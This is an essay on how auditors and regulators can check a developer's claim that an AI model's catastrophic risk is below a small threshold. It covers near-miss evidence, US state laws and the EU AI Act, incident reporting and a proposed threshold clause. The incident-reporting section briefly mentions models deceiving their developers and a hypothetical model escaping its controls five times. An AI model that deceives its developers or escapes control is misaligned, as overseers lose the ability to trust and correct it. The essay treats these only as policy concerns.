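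How much a catastrophe should change an auditor's mind depends on what they had reason to believe beforehand. If they thought the lower figure was ten times as likely as the higher one, they should now think the higher figure is ten times as likely. If good evidence had made them 1,000 to 1 confident in the lower figure, they should still favour it by 10 to 1. In practice they would also learn how the disaster happened, which could be much more informative than the number of catastrophes. If the attackers used a route that the company had called impossible in its safety argument, that argument was wrong, but the company's estimate may still have been honest, and even reasonable, given the evidence it had.

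### Why near misses carry more information

A near miss is an event in which some safeguards against a disaster fail but the disaster doesn't happen. Near misses are more common than disasters, so their rate is easier to estimate.

Suppose a company expects one serious breach of its safeguards every ten years and thinks each breach has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the 1,000-death event. The yearly risk is then 1 in 10,000. A critic accepts the 1 in 1,000 figure but expects ten breaches a year, which makes the yearly risk 1 in 100. If breaches happen independently, the probability of a year without one is about 0.90 on the company's estimate and 0.00005 on the critic's, so such a year would favour the company's estimate by about 20,000 to 1. Three breaches in the year, even if nobody was hurt, would favour the critic's estimate by 50 to 1.

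This works only if someone would have noticed the breaches. If the company's monitoring catches one breach in ten, the critic should expect to see one a year instead of ten, and a year with none on record favours the company by only 2.7 to 1. That is no stronger evidence than 100 model-years without a catastrophe. An auditor can estimate the detection rate by staging harmless breaches without warning the monitoring team and counting how many the team finds.

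Near misses also can't settle disagreements about how likely a breach is to lead to disaster. If the critic had accepted the company's breach rate but put that chance at 1 in 10, both would expect the same number of near misses.

### What current rules let auditors examine

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for an outside review about once a year. Anthropic limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find out whether risk reports came out on time and whether the public version disclosed every redaction. Whether a rating of "very low" was justified is outside the review's focus. (METR's reviews did consider that, but they are separate.)

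California's SB 53 doesn't require even this much. The law firm ZwillGen notes that it leaves out the annual third-party audits that the state's vetoed SB 1047 would have required. SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

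Illinois has gone furthest of the states. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, though the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

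The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. Officials could therefore receive a favourable conclusion with the reasons for it blacked out.

In Illinois, the auditor assesses whether the developer "substantially complied" with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to comply with its own safety framework, and it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and in good faith. If a company's framework contained the limit of 1 in 10,000, or the company announced that its model met such a limit, the auditor would apparently have to consider whether the company had good grounds for saying the model met it, as well as whether it had followed its procedures.

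| Rules | Outside checks | What authorities receive | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | No required audit | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No required audit | The same, with incident reports due in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's Act | Yearly audit from 2028 | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
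| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Outside evaluators for many models, and tests by the Commission | Safety frameworks, reports on each model and serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's powers are the broadest. The Act lets the European Commission demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Companies that sign the Code must also give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The Commission could therefore rerun a company's tests, which the American state laws don't provide for, but it still couldn't measure the yearly chance of 1,000 deaths.

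The American fines are small compared with the money at stake. If releasing a model a month early is worth $10 million to a company, a $1 million fine won't deter it even if it is certain to pay. For a company with $30 billion in yearly turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $900 million.

### A penalty for being precise

California and New York can both fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The California clause, in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), lets only the attorney general sue. New York's wording, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is similar. These clauses give companies' voluntary promises some legal force, but they also make precise promises riskier for the company. An auditor can catch a company that promised to keep risk below 1 in 10,000 and released a model its own staff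 put at 1 in 2,000, but would find it much harder to catch one that promised to keep risk "acceptable".

Most companies had already chosen vague commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. They scored the written commitments, not the companies' conduct, so some companies may be more careful in practice, but an auditor still needs a clear commitment to compare that practice with.

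A limit set by the state would remove the incentive to be vague. California may be moving toward one. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state report in November recommended that California set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals, and the announcement doesn't mention a numerical limit on risk.

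### Incident reports leave out most near misses

The state laws require developers to report the wrong incidents for checking a small probability. In Illinois and New York, only one category of critical safety incident, models deceiving their developers, can apply when nobody has been harmed. Stealing a model, tampering with it or losing control of it counts only if it leads to death or injury, and another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. In California, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that result in actual harm, according to a California Legislature analysis.

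Under these definitions, a company whose model escaped its controls five times without hurting anyone might have nothing to report, even though those escapes could be the best available evidence that its risk estimate was too low. Lawmakers had some reason for the narrower definition, because under a broader one companies could overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports. A regulator could avoid that by asking for monthly counts of minor breaches and full reports only of serious ones.

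Singer and colleagues want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They consider how incident reports are sorted to be one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. The November recommendations would also expand incident reporting. Neither proposal would help much unless the extra reports covered harmless failures and included some measure of how hard the company had looked for them.

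### Who will do the audits?

Two laws that California's governor signed in September 2026 are meant to create a supply of qualified auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. SB 813 has a state agency choose "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria.

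*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines an AI audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. This definition is procedural, although auditing organisations must also be able to assess risk itself. Companies don't have to hire one. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, its having passed an audit is relevant but not conclusive. This seems right for rare disasters, since a good audit is evidence of care but doesn't guarantee safety.

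Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California is still grappling with conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing general-purpose technology. There are few experts, and they move between organizations. Since working on the study *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' confidential risk summaries under SB 53. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but rules barring everyone with such ties might leave few people able to do the work.

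### Do procedural audits only certify paperwork?

A serious criticism of procedural audits is that a company could hold every required meeting, file every report on time and still release a model based on a terrible argument. The auditor would confirm that the company had followed its procedures, and the public would hear that the model had passed an audit. That could be worse than no audit, because people might become less cautious.

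Defenders of auditing the procedure can answer that, for rare events, an auditor can check little else. Nobody can observe a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and the record of outcomes gives almost no evidence about it, so the auditor has to examine how the company arrived at its figure. Nuclear regulators accept the same limitation in their earthquake studies.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify every procedural audit. An audit's value as evidence depends on how much likelier a sound estimate is to pass than an unsound one. If an auditor checks that the right people signed the right documents, 95% of sound estimates might pass, along with 90% of unsound ones. Passing would then favour soundness by less than 1.1 to 1. If an outside team instead tries to reproduce the estimate from the evidence, 90% of sound estimates might pass but only 30% of unsound ones. Passing would then favour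 soundness by 3 to 1, which is slightly more than 100 quiet model-years favour a risk of 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 100. The company can also get this result before it releases the model.

The complaint is fair if a review like Anthropic's yearly one is the only check. It is much weaker against an audit that opens sealed estimates, reruns tests, stages breaches and asks a second team to redo the reasoning, because a company with a bad estimate could easily fail those procedures.

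### A threshold that an auditor could check

The clause below rewrites the invented threshold so that an auditor would know what to look for. It uses the evidential reading because an auditor can check what the evidence justified without finding out what anyone believed or measuring a probability that can't be measured. It uses the mean so that a small possibility of a large risk counts, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

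| Part of the clause | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Limit | A developer may release a model, or rely on it internally, only while a current assessment puts its risk at or below 1 in 10,000. |
| Meaning of "risk" | The probability that an event in the next 12 months kills more than 1,000 people and would not have done so without the model. "Probability" means the credence that the evidence justifies in a reasonable assessor with no stake in the decision. |
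| Assessor | An independent body that the regulator selects and pays from a levy on developers. The developer deposits its own estimate before the assessor begins. |
| Evidence | Everything relevant that the developer knows by the assessment date, or would have learned from reasonable tests, and the regulator's estimate of the number and skill of likely attackers. |
| Statistic | The mean of the assessor's distribution for the yearly chance of such an event, with an allowance for the possibility that the safety argument is wrong. |
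| Period | An assessment lasts 12 months. It lapses early if someone steals the model, if the developer substantially changes the model or its safeguards, or if a safeguard that the assessor relied on fails. |
| Test for breach | A developer is in breach if it releases or relies on a model without a current assessment within the limit. It is also in breach if it withheld evidence that would probably have put the assessment over the limit. A disaster does not by itself prove a breach, and a year without one is no defence. |

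Suppose an assessor who has seen all the evidence puts a model's risk at 1 in 30,000, and three months later the model contributes to a disaster. The developer has not broken the rule. But if investigators find that the developer withheld a test result that would have raised the estimate to 1 in 4,000, then the developer broke the rule, and would have broken it even if the disaster had never happened.
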